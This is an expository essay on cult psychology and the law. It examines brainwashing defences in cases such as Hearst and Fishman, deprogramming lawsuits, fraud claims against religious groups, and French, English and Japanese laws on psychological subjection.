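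On a modified version of the Group Psychological Abuse Scale, a total of 74 or more is the proposed cut-off for distinguishing former members of abusive groups from ordinary members of the community. That is an average answer of about 2.6 on a five-point scale, which is below the middle. The cut-off may separate those two samples well, but a contented former monk might also score 74 or more, because he lived with other members, obeyed his superiors and gave up his career.

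A better comparison is with people who left demanding groups that few would call abusive. Chambers and colleagues cite a master's thesis by Adams (1993), which compared former members of the Cincinnati Church of Christ, which many people describe as a cult, with former members of a mainstream Christian campus group. The first group scored much higher on all four parts of the scale. *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* (Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira, 2023) describes another scale, developed with a far larger sample of 1,480 former members, of whom 946 were victims of group abuse and 534 were not. Such comparisons can help researchers find items that distinguish abuse from ordinary commitment, but any cut-off based on them depends on how the researchers decided who was a victim.

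To show that a group's control caused later distress, researchers would have to measure people before they joined and follow both those who stayed and those who did not. The study could also include Zablocki's proposed measure of exit costs. It would need the group's cooperation, which is hard but possible to get, since the Unification Church gave Barker a full list of its British members.

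## Can brainwashing excuse a crime?

Questionnaires can compare groups, but a criminal court has to judge what one person did. Some defendants have argued that a group changed them so thoroughly that they should not be held responsible for what they did under its influence. American judges and juries have rarely accepted this argument, partly because of the state of the research and partly because such defendants don't fit well within the established legal excuses.

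### The trial of Patty Hearst

On 4 February 1974, the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small revolutionary group, abducted Patricia Hearst from her apartment in Berkeley, California. She was nineteen and came from a rich newspaper family. For about eight weeks her captors kept her blindfolded in closets, threatened to kill her and lectured her on their politics. She said members of the group also raped her.

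In April the group released a recording in which Hearst said she had decided to stay and fight. Less than two weeks later, a security camera photographed her holding a carbine during a bank robbery in San Francisco. In May she fired at a sporting goods shop in Los Angeles to help two other members escape after a shoplifting attempt. When police arrested her in September 1975, she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla".

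Hearst's trial for armed bank robbery began early in 1976. Her lawyer, F. Lee Bailey, argued that she had taken part because she believed the others would kill her if she didn't. According to Melton, the best-known experts who testified for her were Louis Jolyon West and Robert Lifton, who had both studied prisoners of the Chinese. Singer, who later became the leading expert witness on cults, did not testify about brainwashing at this trial. The prosecution's psychiatrists told the jury that Hearst had joined willingly, and one described her as a rebel who had been looking for a cause.

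The jury convicted Patty Hearst on 20 March 1976. She served less than two years of a seven-year sentence before President Carter commuted it. President Clinton pardoned her in 2001.

The shooting in Los Angeles badly damaged her defence. She had been alone in a van while her companions were in the shop, and she could have driven away. The defence experts argued that a terrified captive stops looking for chances to escape. This is plausible and resembles what Zablocki later wrote about exit costs. But the verdict does not show whether the jurors disbelieved the experts or believed them and still thought she had no legal excuse.

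### Why neither duress nor insanity fitted

Duress excuses a person who commits a crime because somebody threatens him with immediate death or serious injury and he has no reasonable way to escape. The standard example is a man who drives a getaway car with a gun at his head. He does not want the robbery to succeed, and he would stop driving if the threat ended.

Stronger evidence that the group had changed Patty Hearst's goals weakened her claim of duress, because a captive who has adopted her captors' aims wants the robbery to succeed. Hearst testified that she had acted out of fear, which would mean that her revolutionary statements were a pretence. The public's idea of "brainwashing" largely suggested that she had meant them. Her lawyer, F. Lee Bailey, needed the jury to believe that she was afraid the whole time, including during the months when nobody was guarding her.

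Insanity requires a mental disease or defect. Bailey had spoken of "induced insanity" before the trial, but Hearst did not plead insanity. She knew that she was in a bank and that robbing it was a crime. In 1976, federal courts in California also accepted an insanity plea from a defendant whose mental disease or defect left him substantially unable to obey the law. Hearst would still have needed to have such a condition, and adopting extreme politics under pressure is not in itself a mental disease or defect.

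She could not easily deny criminal intent either. A convert who points a gun at bank staff intends to help take the money, even if someone else gave her the idea.

### Delgado's proposal

Richard Delgado, an American law professor, proposed a separate defence in the *Minnesota Law Review* in 1978. He accepted that victims of coercive persuasion may commit crimes knowingly, and even enthusiastically. But he argued that the guilty state of mind is not really theirs, and that courts should attribute it to the captors, who created it for their own purposes.

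Courts already do something similar when a murderer tricks a messenger into delivering poison, blaming the murderer and excusing the messenger. But the messenger is innocent because he does not know about the poison, whereas Delgado's defendant knows what she is doing. His proposal therefore also depends on the claim that people are not responsible for an intention if someone else implanted it by illegitimate means.

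Joshua Dressler, another law professor, attacked this claim in the same journal the following year. He argued that everyone's intentions have an origin, which criminal courts do not normally consider. If a court excused Hearst because of the origin of her beliefs, it would have trouble explaining why it should punish a man whose parents taught him to steal, since he did not choose his parents. Dressler feared that the law would end up treating nobody as responsible.

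A defender of Delgado can answer that Hearst was an adult with her own values, and that identifiable people used force to replace those values within weeks. A court can compare her with the person she was before, but the thief has no earlier self, because his upbringing made him who he is. This distinction seems sound for a kidnap victim or a prisoner like Dr. Vincent. It helps Amy less, because she took many of the steps towards the hijacking herself.

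The defence would also be hard to prove. Anyone facing prison has a reason to claim that she was brainwashed. A defendant who gave up the group's beliefs soon after arrest would look suspicious, although Lifton found that the beliefs of sincere converts often faded soon after release. If she kept those beliefs, an acquittal would free someone who still wanted to commit the same crimes. No American state has adopted Delgado's defence.

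### Steven Fishman and the lawsuits

Hearst's captors had locked her up. A later case raised the harder question of whether a court should hear the same argument from someone who joined a group without being kidnapped.

In September 1988, federal prosecutors charged Steven Fishman with eleven counts of mail fraud. They alleged that over nearly five years he had cheated the federal courts by claiming money and securities from settlements of shareholder lawsuits. Two months later he gave notice that he would plead insanity and argue that influence techniques used by the Church of Scientology were one cause of his mental state. He said he had belonged to the church since 1979, but the prosecution said he had joined in 1986, after committing most of the offences.

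Fishman wanted to call two experts, and the prosecution asked the judge to exclude both. Jensen's opinion in *United States v. Fishman* (1990) describes what they would have told the jury.

Singer had examined Fishman shortly after he was charged. She thought he was extremely suggestible, obsessive and eccentric before he met any Scientologists. In her opinion, the church's techniques acted on this condition and severely clouded his reasoning, so that he lived in a delusional world of his own for at least five years.

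Richard Ofshe, a social psychologist, would have described the techniques. He believed that Scientology regularly led people to think they had superhuman powers. He would also have testified that the church had spent nearly ten years manipulating Fishman to further its own fraud scheme, and that Fishman was little more than a clerk or fall guy in it. Ofshe was a defence witness, and Jensen did not rule on whether his claims were true.

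### The mugger and the beggar

Jensen applied the *general acceptance test* from the 1923 case *Frye v. United States*. Under this test, scientific testimony is admissible only if the theory behind it is generally accepted in its field. The side offering the testimony has to prove that the theory is accepted.

The prosecution argued that Lifton and Schein had considered physical force essential to thought reform. Jensen read Schein's definition more broadly and accepted that the two men had described a continuum, on which he placed cults, college fraternities, the armed forces and Alcoholics Anonymous. He also wrote that they had found coercive persuasion "remarkably effective", but neither of them had reported that about lasting conversion.

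Jensen asked whether other scientists accepted what Singer and Ofshe had added. He understood them to claim that persuasion without physical force can overcome a person's free will, and that they could identify how much non-physical coercion is needed to overcome the will of a particular personality.

To explain why scientists disagreed, Jensen borrowed a comparison from one of the briefs. Some people give money to a harmless beggar, but nearly everyone gives it to a mugger who holds a knife to their throat. Nobody can observe free will directly, so observers have to infer coercion from how much a situation narrows what most people do. Everyone, including scientists, agrees that armed mugging is coercive enough to overcome free will. Jensen thought cult techniques were closer to begging because they involved no force or threat of force. He found no agreement that they remove free will or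 on how to measure the loss.

Jensen's comparison of the mugger and the beggar is a good test of recruitment, and Barker's workshop guests behaved like people who had met a beggar. It is less helpful about long-standing members, because the two examples leave out the middle of the continuum he had just described. A woman who expects to lose her children, home and hope of salvation if she disobeys is not being mugged, but she has much more to fear than someone who walks past a beggar.

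The two sides had filed equal numbers of statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists, and Jensen concluded that experts "disagree as to whether or not there is agreement". He did not need to settle the dispute, because Fishman had to prove general acceptance and an even split was enough for him to lose. Jensen also cited Lifton's warning against treating cults as mainly a legal or psychiatric problem.

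### What the jury could still hear

Jensen granted the prosecution's request in part and denied it in part.

| Proposed evidence | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ofshe on Scientology and its effect on Fishman | Excluded entirely | He was not a mental health professional, his evidence was irrelevant and likely to prejudice the jury, and his theory lacked general acceptance |
| Singer on whether Fishman had a mental defect at the time | Allowed | She was a qualified psychologist, and insanity was at issue |
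| Singer on what Fishman had told her about Scientology | Allowed | It formed part of her examination |
| Singer's thought reform theory, as support for her opinion | Excluded | The theory lacked general acceptance |
| Singer on defects of will, as support for her opinion | Excluded | The federal insanity statute does not cover them |
| Evidence that Fishman lacked the intent to defraud | Excluded | It rested entirely on the thought reform testimony |

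Fishman could therefore still plead insanity, and Singer could still testify that he was insane, but not that Scientology had made him insane through thought reform. He began a five-year prison sentence later that year.

The insanity statute would have caused trouble for Fishman even if all psychologists had agreed with Singer. The statute, which Congress passed in 1984, requires a defendant to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a severe mental disease or defect left him unable to appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong. Jensen explains that Congress deliberately left out defects of will, so a man who knew that fraud was wrong but could not stop himself has no defence under the statute.

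Theories of coercive persuasion mostly describe effects on a person's will rather than their understanding. The obedient member Zablocki describes understands his orders, and Hearst understood what a bank robbery was. Fishman's lawyers saw this difficulty, so they conceded that he had felt no irresistible impulse and argued that Scientology had damaged his understanding.

A man whose group has persuaded him that fraud is right will struggle to show that he could not appreciate its wrongfulness if he knows that the law and nearly everyone outside the group condemn it. He would also have to prove a severe mental disease. The insanity plea has the best chance when the defendant is also delusional, as Singer believed Fishman was, but the defense then rests mainly on the illness, and the jury has little need of a theory about cults.

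Fishman also argued *diminished capacity*, claiming that he had been unable to form the intent to deceive that mail fraud requires. If this argument had succeeded, he would have been fully acquitted, whereas a court can commit a defendant to a hospital if it finds him insane. Jensen rejected the argument because he had already excluded the testimony that was Fishman's only evidence for it.

### What did the psychologists' association reject?

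Because the individual experts were evenly divided, Jensen gave more weight to their professional organisations. His ruling therefore depended a good deal on a dispute inside the American Psychological Association (APA), and both sides still describe that dispute misleadingly. CESNUR has put most of the documents online, but they come from the APA itself.

The American Psychological Association set up a Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Methods of Persuasion and Control in 1983. Singer chaired it, and its members included West and Michael Langone, so the leading critics of cults were writing the report. *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association* (Amitrani and Di Marzio, 2000) quotes the task force's original instructions, which were to determine when psychologists and others could properly use coercive techniques and whether the association should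 recommend limits to protect the public.

The task force reported to the association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility, which received a draft in the autumn of 1986. That December, Thomas (1986), a member of the association's staff, wrote to the task force in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* that board members had mostly thought the draft was good. They had sent it to outside reviewers because the subject was so important, and would discuss it again in May 1987.

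In the meantime, a different part of the American Psychological Association took a position in *Molko*, a California civil case. Two former members of the Unification Church were suing the church and wanted Singer to testify. On 10 February 1987, the association and 23 scholars, including Barker, Melton, Richardson and Robbins, filed a brief arguing that her theory of coercive persuasion was "not a meaningful scientific concept". They objected that nobody could verify her data, that her informants were not impartial, and that she had not shown that membership caused the harm she found in former members.

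Members of the association complained that it had prejudged its own task force. In a motion to the court that March, the American Psychological Association (1987) withdrew its signature, calling its endorsement "premature, for organizational reasons". It said it was not endorsing the opposite view and might yet agree with the brief. The 23 scholars remained signatories. Two years later, after reviewing the file, the association's chief executive and one of its lawyers confirmed in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* that the directors had voted narrowly to withdraw, for procedural reasons (Fowler and Bigg, 1989), so the withdrawal did not retract the criticism or amount to a victory for Singer.

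The outside reviews of her report were harsh. Jeffrey Fisher, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, called it biased and unscientific in tone, and said it drew firm conclusions in an area with no good data. He complained that it attributed harm, without evidence, to all of some 3,000 supposed cults, and that the kinds of dependency it described also occur between doctors and patients. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, of the University of Haifa, had no sympathy for the groups and thought many gurus were dishonest. But he wrote that psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion and should admit it, and that the word "brainwashing" explained nothing.

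The board then rejected the report. It wrote in the American Psychological Association's memorandum to the task force, *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987), that the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach necessary for APA imprimatur". It asked the task force members not to distribute the report without mentioning this judgment. The board also said it did not have enough information to take "a position on this issue".

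The memorandum is dated 11 May 1987, but Jensen put the rejection in October 1988. The earlier date is right, since it matches the meeting Thomas had announced, and both outside reviews date from the preceding February and March. Jensen's description of the rejection closely follows the wording of Fowler and Bigg, who give no date for it. The California Supreme Court decided *Molko* in October 1988, so somebody may have confused the two events. Fowler and Bigg recall that the board's warning also covered "any subsequent version" of the report, but they mention only one rejection.

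The two sides also disagree about what the board rejected. Massimo Introvigne, the director of CESNUR, told a German parliamentary commission that the association had rejected brainwashing theories about religious movements as unscientific. After critics accused him of lying, he argued in *Liar, Liar* that the report represented those theories faithfully, so rejecting the report meant rejecting the theories. He thinks the "issue" on which the board took no position was the much broader problem of unethical persuasion. Amitrani and Di Marzio, writing in a journal published by critics of cults, reply that the board rejected one report for its poor methods and took no position on the theory.

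Their reading is closer to the text. The board criticised the report, but a report can be bad even if the theory it defends is true. The strongest statements Introvigne quotes against the theory come from a reviewer's letter and from the brief that the association had withdrawn. The board cited its reviewers' agreement that the report had serious deficiencies, but this does not mean it adopted all their opinions. Introvigne also claims Jensen agreed that cult critics had misused Lifton's work, but Jensen rejected the prosecution's reading of Lifton and Schein and cited only Lifton's reservations.

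But Amitrani and Di Marzio go too far when they call the memorandum relatively unimportant. Fishman had to show that psychologists generally accepted Singer's theory, and their main association had just refused to endorse her best statement of it. The refusal was strong evidence against general acceptance, though it did not show that the theory was false. The American Sociological Association did not help Fishman either, since it signed a similar brief in 1989, withdrew after protests from Ofshe and other members, and then supported neither side.

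Singer and Ofshe later sued both associations and several scholars, alleging a conspiracy to discredit them, and lost.

### The test since 1993

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court replaced the Frye rule in federal courts. Judges now consider whether a theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often its method gives the wrong answer, and whether scientists generally accept it. An expert can in principle testify about a theory that lacks general acceptance. Many states have adopted the same approach.

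This might have made it easier for experts on cults to testify, and two of Singer's critics, Dick Anthony and Thomas Robbins, worried that it would. Richardson and Ginsburg (1998), in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Evidence in Light of Daubert*, argued that such testimony should fail the new test too. Some versions of the theory, they wrote, count joining a strange group as evidence of brainwashing in itself, so nothing a member did could disprove those versions. Other versions make false predictions. If brainwashing changed people permanently, few would leave, but most members of these groups do. If it damaged their personalities, psychological tests should show this, but the tests had found few differences between members and other people.

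Richardson had worked for opponents of this testimony in several cases, and his evidence counts mainly against the strong version of the theory. These objections don't apply to Zablocki's claim about exit costs, but that claim is untested, so an expert who relied on it in court would have little evidence to show the judge.

The error rate is a bigger obstacle. Suppose that 10 of a group's 100 members have acted under coercive persuasion, and that an expert correctly identifies nine of them but also wrongly identifies 18 of the other 90. Two-thirds of the 27 people she identifies would be wrongly classified. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real error rate because researchers have no independent way to establish which members were coerced.

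When Richardson and Ginsburg wrote, they knew of no court that had applied *Daubert* to brainwashing testimony, and it was unclear whether the decision covered psychology at all. The Supreme Court removed most of that doubt in 1999, when it ruled in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony. A 2023 amendment to the federal rules made explicit that the side calling an expert must show that the testimony is probably reliable.

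The change would probably not have helped Fishman much. Jensen had several other reasons for excluding Ofshe, and the insanity statute would still have kept Singer from relying on defects of will.

### Later defendants

Defendants have continued to blame indoctrination, with mixed results. In 2002, seventeen-year-old Lee Boyd Malvo and John Allen Muhammad, a much older man who treated him as a son, shot people at random around Washington, D.C. Malvo's lawyers pleaded insanity and argued that Muhammad had indoctrinated him. A Virginia jury convicted him of murder in 2003 but chose life imprisonment over death, a decision in which his age may have mattered as much as the indoctrination.

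Jacques and Karen Robidoux belonged to a small religious sect in Massachusetts. Their baby son starved to death in 1999 after another member claimed that God had told them how to feed him. A jury convicted the father of first-degree murder. He later argued that his lawyer should have presented evidence of brainwashing and mental illness, but a federal appeals court rejected his claim in 2011, noting that "cult-brainwashing arguments rarely succeed". Karen Robidoux's lawyer argued at her trial in 2004 that the sect had brainwashed and abused her. The jury acquitted her of second-degree murder and convicted her only of assault and battery. Jurors do not give reasons, so they may have accepted this argument or doubted that she meant her son to die.

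Isabella Pollok was a student at Sarah Lawrence College, near New York, when her roommate's father, Lawrence Ray, moved into their student housing and began to dominate a group of students. She later helped him handle money he extorted from one of them. Pollok pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, and her lawyers asked for leniency because Ray had manipulated and abused her as well. In 2023, after Ray had received sixty years in prison, a federal judge sentenced her to four and a half.

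At sentencing, a judge can consider a cult's influence on a defendant without ruling that it removed the defendant's free will. The judge can also consider a wider range of evidence than a jury may hear at trial, so neither the general acceptance test nor *Daubert* prevents the judge from hearing evidence of that influence.

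## What can the law do about a group that controls its members?

Criminal defendants invoked coercive persuasion to escape punishment, while families and former members wanted to use it against the groups, either to get a relative out or to hold the group liable for what it had done. Civil courts were wary of claims that a group had imposed a belief on someone, but were more willing to act when a plaintiff could identify a lie or another specific act. Several legislatures have since written laws about such acts.

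### Confinement as a cure

In the early 1970s Ted Patrick became known for taking young people out of groups such as the Children of God at their parents' request and "deprogramming" them. Christianity Today's *Ted Patrick Acquitted* points to the legal exception that protected him. The law excused people who committed a crime, even kidnapping, to prevent a greater harm, so parents had a defence if they could persuade a jury that the group was more harmful than the abduction.

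In a typical deprogramming, relatives or hired men took the member to a house or motel, guarded the exits, and controlled whom he saw and what he heard. Former members and others argued with him about the group, sometimes for days, until he gave it up. Deprogramming fits Schein's definition of coercive persuasion better than most of the groups' own methods did, because the member was usually locked in. It also raises the same doubt about the result, since a man who recants under guard may have changed his mind or may only want to go home.

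Deprogrammers replied that the group had already disabled the member's judgment, and that keeping him away from the group for a while restored it. This would be a serious argument if members could not decide to leave on their own, but most of the people who joined the Unification Church after Barker's workshops left within two years without being deprogrammed.

Some parents asked a judge to make the confinement lawful. California allowed courts to appoint a conservator for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". State law had included similar wording since 1891, mainly to protect the property of people who could not manage it themselves. In March 1977 a judge used the conservatorship law to give parents temporary control over five adult members of the Unification Church.

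The five appealed. Before the court decided, three signed papers ending their part in the case, and their lawyers said they could not tell whether the first had signed freely. The California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977) set aside the orders for the other two. The judges accepted that some of the testimony, if true, showed coercive persuasion. But they found the statute too vague to justify taking away a person's liberty, and nobody had shown that these adults were physically unhealthy or lacked food, clothing or shelter. If a member was mentally ill, the state had to use its mental health laws, with all their safeguards. They wrote that anything less would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

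The court also relied on religious freedom. To decide whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed these people's lives, a judge would have to examine whether the faith was valid, and the US Constitution does not allow that.

*Katz* bound only California courts, and the state's legislature was already narrowing the statute, but the ruling discouraged such orders elsewhere. New York's legislature passed bills to authorise them in 1980 and 1981, but the governor vetoed both. Families who could not persuade a relative to leave then had to accept that person's decision or break the law.

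### Susan Peterson's sixteen days

In *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980), the Supreme Court of Minnesota was much more favourable to parents. Susan Jungclaus Peterson was 21 and a member of The Way, a religious organisation that sold taped courses. In May 1976 her father collected her from college, but instead of taking her home he drove her to a house in Minneapolis where a deprogrammer was waiting. One of the dissenting judges described him carrying her into a basement bedroom "kicking and screaming". She curled up on the bed, plugged her ears and begged people to let her go. By her account, the deprogrammer told her that papers were ready to commit her to a state hospital if she did not cooperate.

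On the third day her mood changed completely. Over the next two weeks she went roller-skating, played softball in a park and flew to Ohio, where an FBI agent asked whether she was safe. Her parents then asked her to sign a paper releasing them from liability. She refused, stopped a passing police car, went back to her fiancé in The Way and sued.

The jury rejected her claim of false imprisonment but found two women, including the deprogrammer, liable for causing her emotional distress, and awarded her $10,002 in all. The court upheld the verdict, holding that parents who reasonably believe a cult has impaired their adult child's judgment do not falsely imprison the child if she "at some juncture assents".

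The court had good evidence that Peterson was free to leave for thirteen of the sixteen days, but that evidence cannot show that she was free during the first three. The court got around this by attributing her refusals to the cult's influence and treating her later agreement as her own choice. To do so, it had to assume that The Way had taken away her capacity to consent and that three days of confinement had restored it. A group could use the same reasoning to excuse deceptive recruitment if the recruit was later glad to be a member. The court also gave less weight to Peterson's final decision, which was to return to The Way, than to the earlier days when she went roller-skating.

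Justice James Otis objected that a captive's assent might only be surrender from exhaustion. Four years later, in *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota heard the case of a man who had only pretended to agree. William Eilers, aged 24, was on crutches when hired men seized him and his pregnant wife outside a clinic. They handcuffed him to a bed for at least two days in a room with boarded-up windows. After five and a half days, he jumped out of a car and shouted for help.

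The judge ruled that Eilers's apparent consent was no defence, since many captives would feign it out of fear or to get a chance to escape. He distinguished the case from *Peterson* because Eilers had never been free to leave. The deprogrammers said they had feared he would kill himself. But a psychiatric social worker had interviewed him three weeks earlier and found no danger, and the deprogrammers had not tried to use the police, a hospital or a court. Eilers went back to his group, while his wife stayed with the deprogrammers, left the group and divorced him.

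The risk of large damages eventually made abduction too expensive. In 1995 a jury awarded Jason Scott, a young Pentecostal from Washington State, nearly $5 million against the Cult Awareness Network and the men who had tried to deprogramme him. A volunteer for the network had referred his mother to one of the men. The network went bankrupt. By then most people in the field had turned to "exit counselling", which members are free to leave.

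### A promise of flight

Former members could sue a group without asking a court to confine anyone. In 1985 Robert Kropinski, who had spent eleven years in Transcendental Meditation, and six others sued its organisations. *Doe v. Yogi* (1986), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the suits as claims for injuries from practising the technique. According to the Washington Post's *Man Who Said He Didn't Get To Fly Awarded $138,000* (1987), Kropinski testified that teachers had promised him better memory, less stress and a reversal of ageing, and had told him he could learn to fly.

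A jury found two organisations liable for fraud and negligence and awarded Kropinski $137,890 of the $9 million he had asked for. The judge had let jurors hear expert testimony that the movement was a system of thought reform and that it had changed his view of the world without threats or force.

The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit overturned the award in *Robert Kropinski v. World Plan Executive Council* (1988) and sent the case back to the trial court. The judges thought a civil case might not require a theory to be generally accepted, perhaps only to have a significant following among scientists, but they found that Kropinski had not shown even this much for thought reform without physical coercion. Truth About TM's *Lawsuits against the TM organization?*, a page by defenders of the movement, says that no court has ever awarded money to a former practitioner,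 although a jury did award money to Kropinski before the appeal.

Kropinski might have done better if he had sued only over the promise that he would learn to fly. A jury can decide whether a teacher promised that a student would fly, and whether the student did, without relying on a theory of the mind. Even this approach is limited when the defendant is a religion, because American juries may not decide whether a religious doctrine is true.

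### The invitation at the bus stop

In January 1979, two Unification Church recruiters approached David Molko, a recent law school graduate, as he waited for a bus in San Francisco and invited him to dinner. They said they belonged to an "international community" of socially concerned people, and when Molko asked whether they had a religious connection, they said no. That night he rode in a van to the church's camp in Boonville, where lectures and discussions filled the day and a member accompanied him even to the bathroom.

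Molko said twice in the first week that he wanted to go back to San Francisco. The first time, his hosts told him he was free to leave, but both times they urged him to stay, and he did. On the twelfth day he learned who they were. He was angry but stayed, and later he gave the church $6,000 and became a member. Deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left the last session of the California bar examination.

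Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, was changing buses in San Francisco that June when members approached her. At Boonville she asked whether they were "Moonies", and a director of the camp said they were not. The recruiters told her the truth 22 days after meeting her. She too stayed and joined, and deprogrammers later took her off a Los Angeles street.

Both sued, and two lower courts dismissed their claims before trial. In October 1988 the California Supreme Court voted six to one to revive most of them. Justice Stanley Mosk, who wrote for the majority, decided only what a jury could hear.

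| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, for hiding the church's identity | Could go to trial | Deceiving recruits is conduct, which the state may regulate |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Could go to trial | A jury might find the deception outrageous |
| Return of Molko's $6,000 | Could go to trial | The church might have obtained it through undue influence |
| Leal's claim of false imprisonment | Dismissed | It depended on the church's warnings of damnation, which are religious speech |

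For the purposes of the appeal, the church admitted that its members had lied to recruit people. It argued that Molko and Leal had learned the truth before they joined, so the lie had not caused them to join. Molko and Leal replied that coercive persuasion had by then left them unable to act on the truth.

Mosk cited experts on both sides and concluded that their disagreement raised a question of fact for a jury, without deciding who was right. Two years later in *Fishman*, a similar disagreement kept the theory out of the trial because Fishman had to prove that scientists generally accepted it. Molko and Leal only had to show that a factual dispute remained for trial. Mosk added that their own accounts were enough to raise the issue, even without the statements they had filed from Margaret Singer and a psychiatrist.

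Mosk then explained why *Katz* did not bar their fraud claims. The parents in *Katz* wanted to take people out of a religious community against their will and change their beliefs. Molko and Leal had already left, and agreed that their former faith had been sincere. Damages for fraud would leave the church free to worship, preach and raise money, and would at most close "one questionable avenue" for finding new members. The same rule would apply to a political group that hid its name.

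His description of the harm had weaker support. He wrote that many people develop serious psychiatric disorders, including schizophrenia, after coercive persuasion, and cited an article by Richard Delgado and its sources. No study at the time had measured how often this happened or separated the effects of membership from those of deprogramming, which both plaintiffs had gone through.

Justice Carl Anderson dissented in part, in an opinion published as *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*. He argued that persuasion without force is lawful and that courts may not review a religious conversion. He read the testimony to mean that the two had joined because the church answered their personal worries. In the brief that the American Psychological Association had signed and then abandoned, scholars went further and warned that damages would punish group prayer, fasting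 and the confession of sins. Marsha Addis defended the ruling in the Los Angeles Times article *Groups Debate Impact of 'Moonie' Court Ruling on Mainline Religions*, saying it concerned informed consent and conduct, not belief. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether anyone had lost the ability to choose.

The ruling also let the church sue a deprogrammer for conspiring to deprive its members of their right to travel. A court could therefore have found that the church wronged Molko at the bus stop and the deprogrammers wronged him outside the examination hall.

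### Robin George and the Hare Krishnas

Robin George, a schoolgirl from Cypress, California, ran away to join the Hare Krishna movement in the 1970s, and members hid her from her parents. The family sued the International Society for Krishna Consciousness (ISKCON) in 1977, claiming among other things that it had brainwashed her. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, a jury awarded $32.5 million in 1983, and the trial judge cut this to $9.7 million.

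In 1989 an appeals court rejected Robin's brainwashing claim because she had known which movement she was joining, so her case lacked the deception central to *Molko*. The court also dismissed her claims for libel and emotional distress, but it left other awards standing. Robin kept $75,000 for the death of her father, who had a fatal heart attack. Her mother had warned the movement's leaders about his heart while they were hiding Robin. Her mother kept $2.9 million for libel and emotional distress, partly because the movement had circulated a false statement that she had physically abused Robin.

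ISKCON took the case to the US Supreme Court. *U.S. Supreme Court Grants ISKCON Appeal*, an article in ISKCON's own magazine, Back to Godhead, reports that in 1991 the justices set aside a $5 million penalty and told the lower court to reconsider it under a new ruling on punitive damages. That ruling came from an insurance case and did not concern religion or brainwashing.

### Why a lie was easier to prove

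A jury can decide whether a recruiter lied by comparing what he said with what he knew, without knowing how persuasion works or whether the church's teachings are true. But to decide whether a group coerced a belief, the jury needs a way to tell a coerced belief from a sincere one, and the experts hadn't agreed on one.

But fraud covers only part of what Molko and Leal complained about. Suppose a recruit spends three weeks at a camp because of a lie, then learns the truth and stays for four more months. The lie alone may account for the three weeks. To recover anything for the four months, she has to explain why she stayed after learning the truth, which brings back the disputed theory. A group that gives its name at the first meeting avoids the fraud claim, however much it controls its members afterwards.

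Leal's false imprisonment claim shows how religious freedom limits what a member can sue over. She admitted that nobody had restrained or physically threatened her. She stayed because she believed her family would be damned if she left. In Zablocki's terms, the church had created an enormous exit cost, but Mosk held that threats of divine punishment cannot be a basis for damages. This rule is hard to do without, because a court that could punish a church for such a warning could also punish an ordinary preacher who warns of hell. But it also prevents American civil courts from addressing some of the strongest reasons people have for staying in a religious group.

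### France, England and Japan

France was the first of these three countries to write psychological subjection into its criminal law. The members of parliament who drafted the law of June 2001 first proposed an offence of "mental manipulation", but dropped it after churches and civil liberties groups objected. Parliament instead extended an existing offence, the abuse of a person's weakness, which had protected people such as the old and the ill. The extension covers anyone in a state of psychological or physical subjection caused by serious or repeated pressure, or by techniques likely to alter judgment.

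Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant used this state to lead the person to do something seriously harmful to himself. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five for the leader of a group that creates or exploits subjection. In 2004 a court in Nantes convicted Arnaud Mussy, the leader of a small apocalyptic group called Néo-Phare, after one of his followers killed himself. French courts have also applied the offence outside sects, to people who took money from rich and elderly acquaintances. The EU's later rule on manipulative AI combines technique and harm in a similar way.

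In May 2024 France added a separate offence of placing or keeping a person in a state of subjection. The prosecution has to prove the pressure or techniques, the subjection, and either a serious decline in the person's health or a seriously harmful act or omission, but it no longer has to show that the defendant exploited the person's condition. The basic maximum sentence is again three years, and it rises when the victim is a child or the defendant leads a group. The Senate had opposed the new offence, partly because the 2001 law already covered much of the same conduct.

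England and Wales took the idea of coercive control from research on domestic abuse. Under the Serious Crime Act 2015, it is an offence to repeatedly or continuously control or coerce someone if this has a serious effect on the victim and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. The effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts daily life. The jury does not have to decide whether the victim lost her free will. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

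However, the offence applies only between partners, former partners and relatives. A guru who dictates what his unrelated followers eat, wear and spend does not commit it, so prosecutors have to charge him with other crimes. In 2015, for example, a jury convicted Aravindan Balakrishnan, the leader of a tiny Maoist commune in London, of rape, false imprisonment and child cruelty. Campaigners have asked Parliament to extend the offence to groups. This would not be simple, because monasteries and armies also regulate their members' daily lives, and Parliament would have to say what makes that acceptable.

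Japan restricted how organisations solicit donations after a man shot the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in July 2022. The gunman believed that Abe supported the Unification Church, which he blamed for ruining his family because his mother had given it about 100 million yen. The law, passed that December, applies to all kinds of organisation. It forbids fundraisers, for example, to stop people from leaving, exploit their romantic feelings, or play on their fears by claiming spiritual knowledge that only a donation can avert disaster. Fundraisers also may not ask people to borrow money or sell their homes to donate. Donors can cancel gifts obtained by the forbidden methods, and anyone who defies a government order under the law can go to prison for up to a year. A broader clause requires organisations to take care not to suppress a donor's free will, but it carries no criminal penalty.

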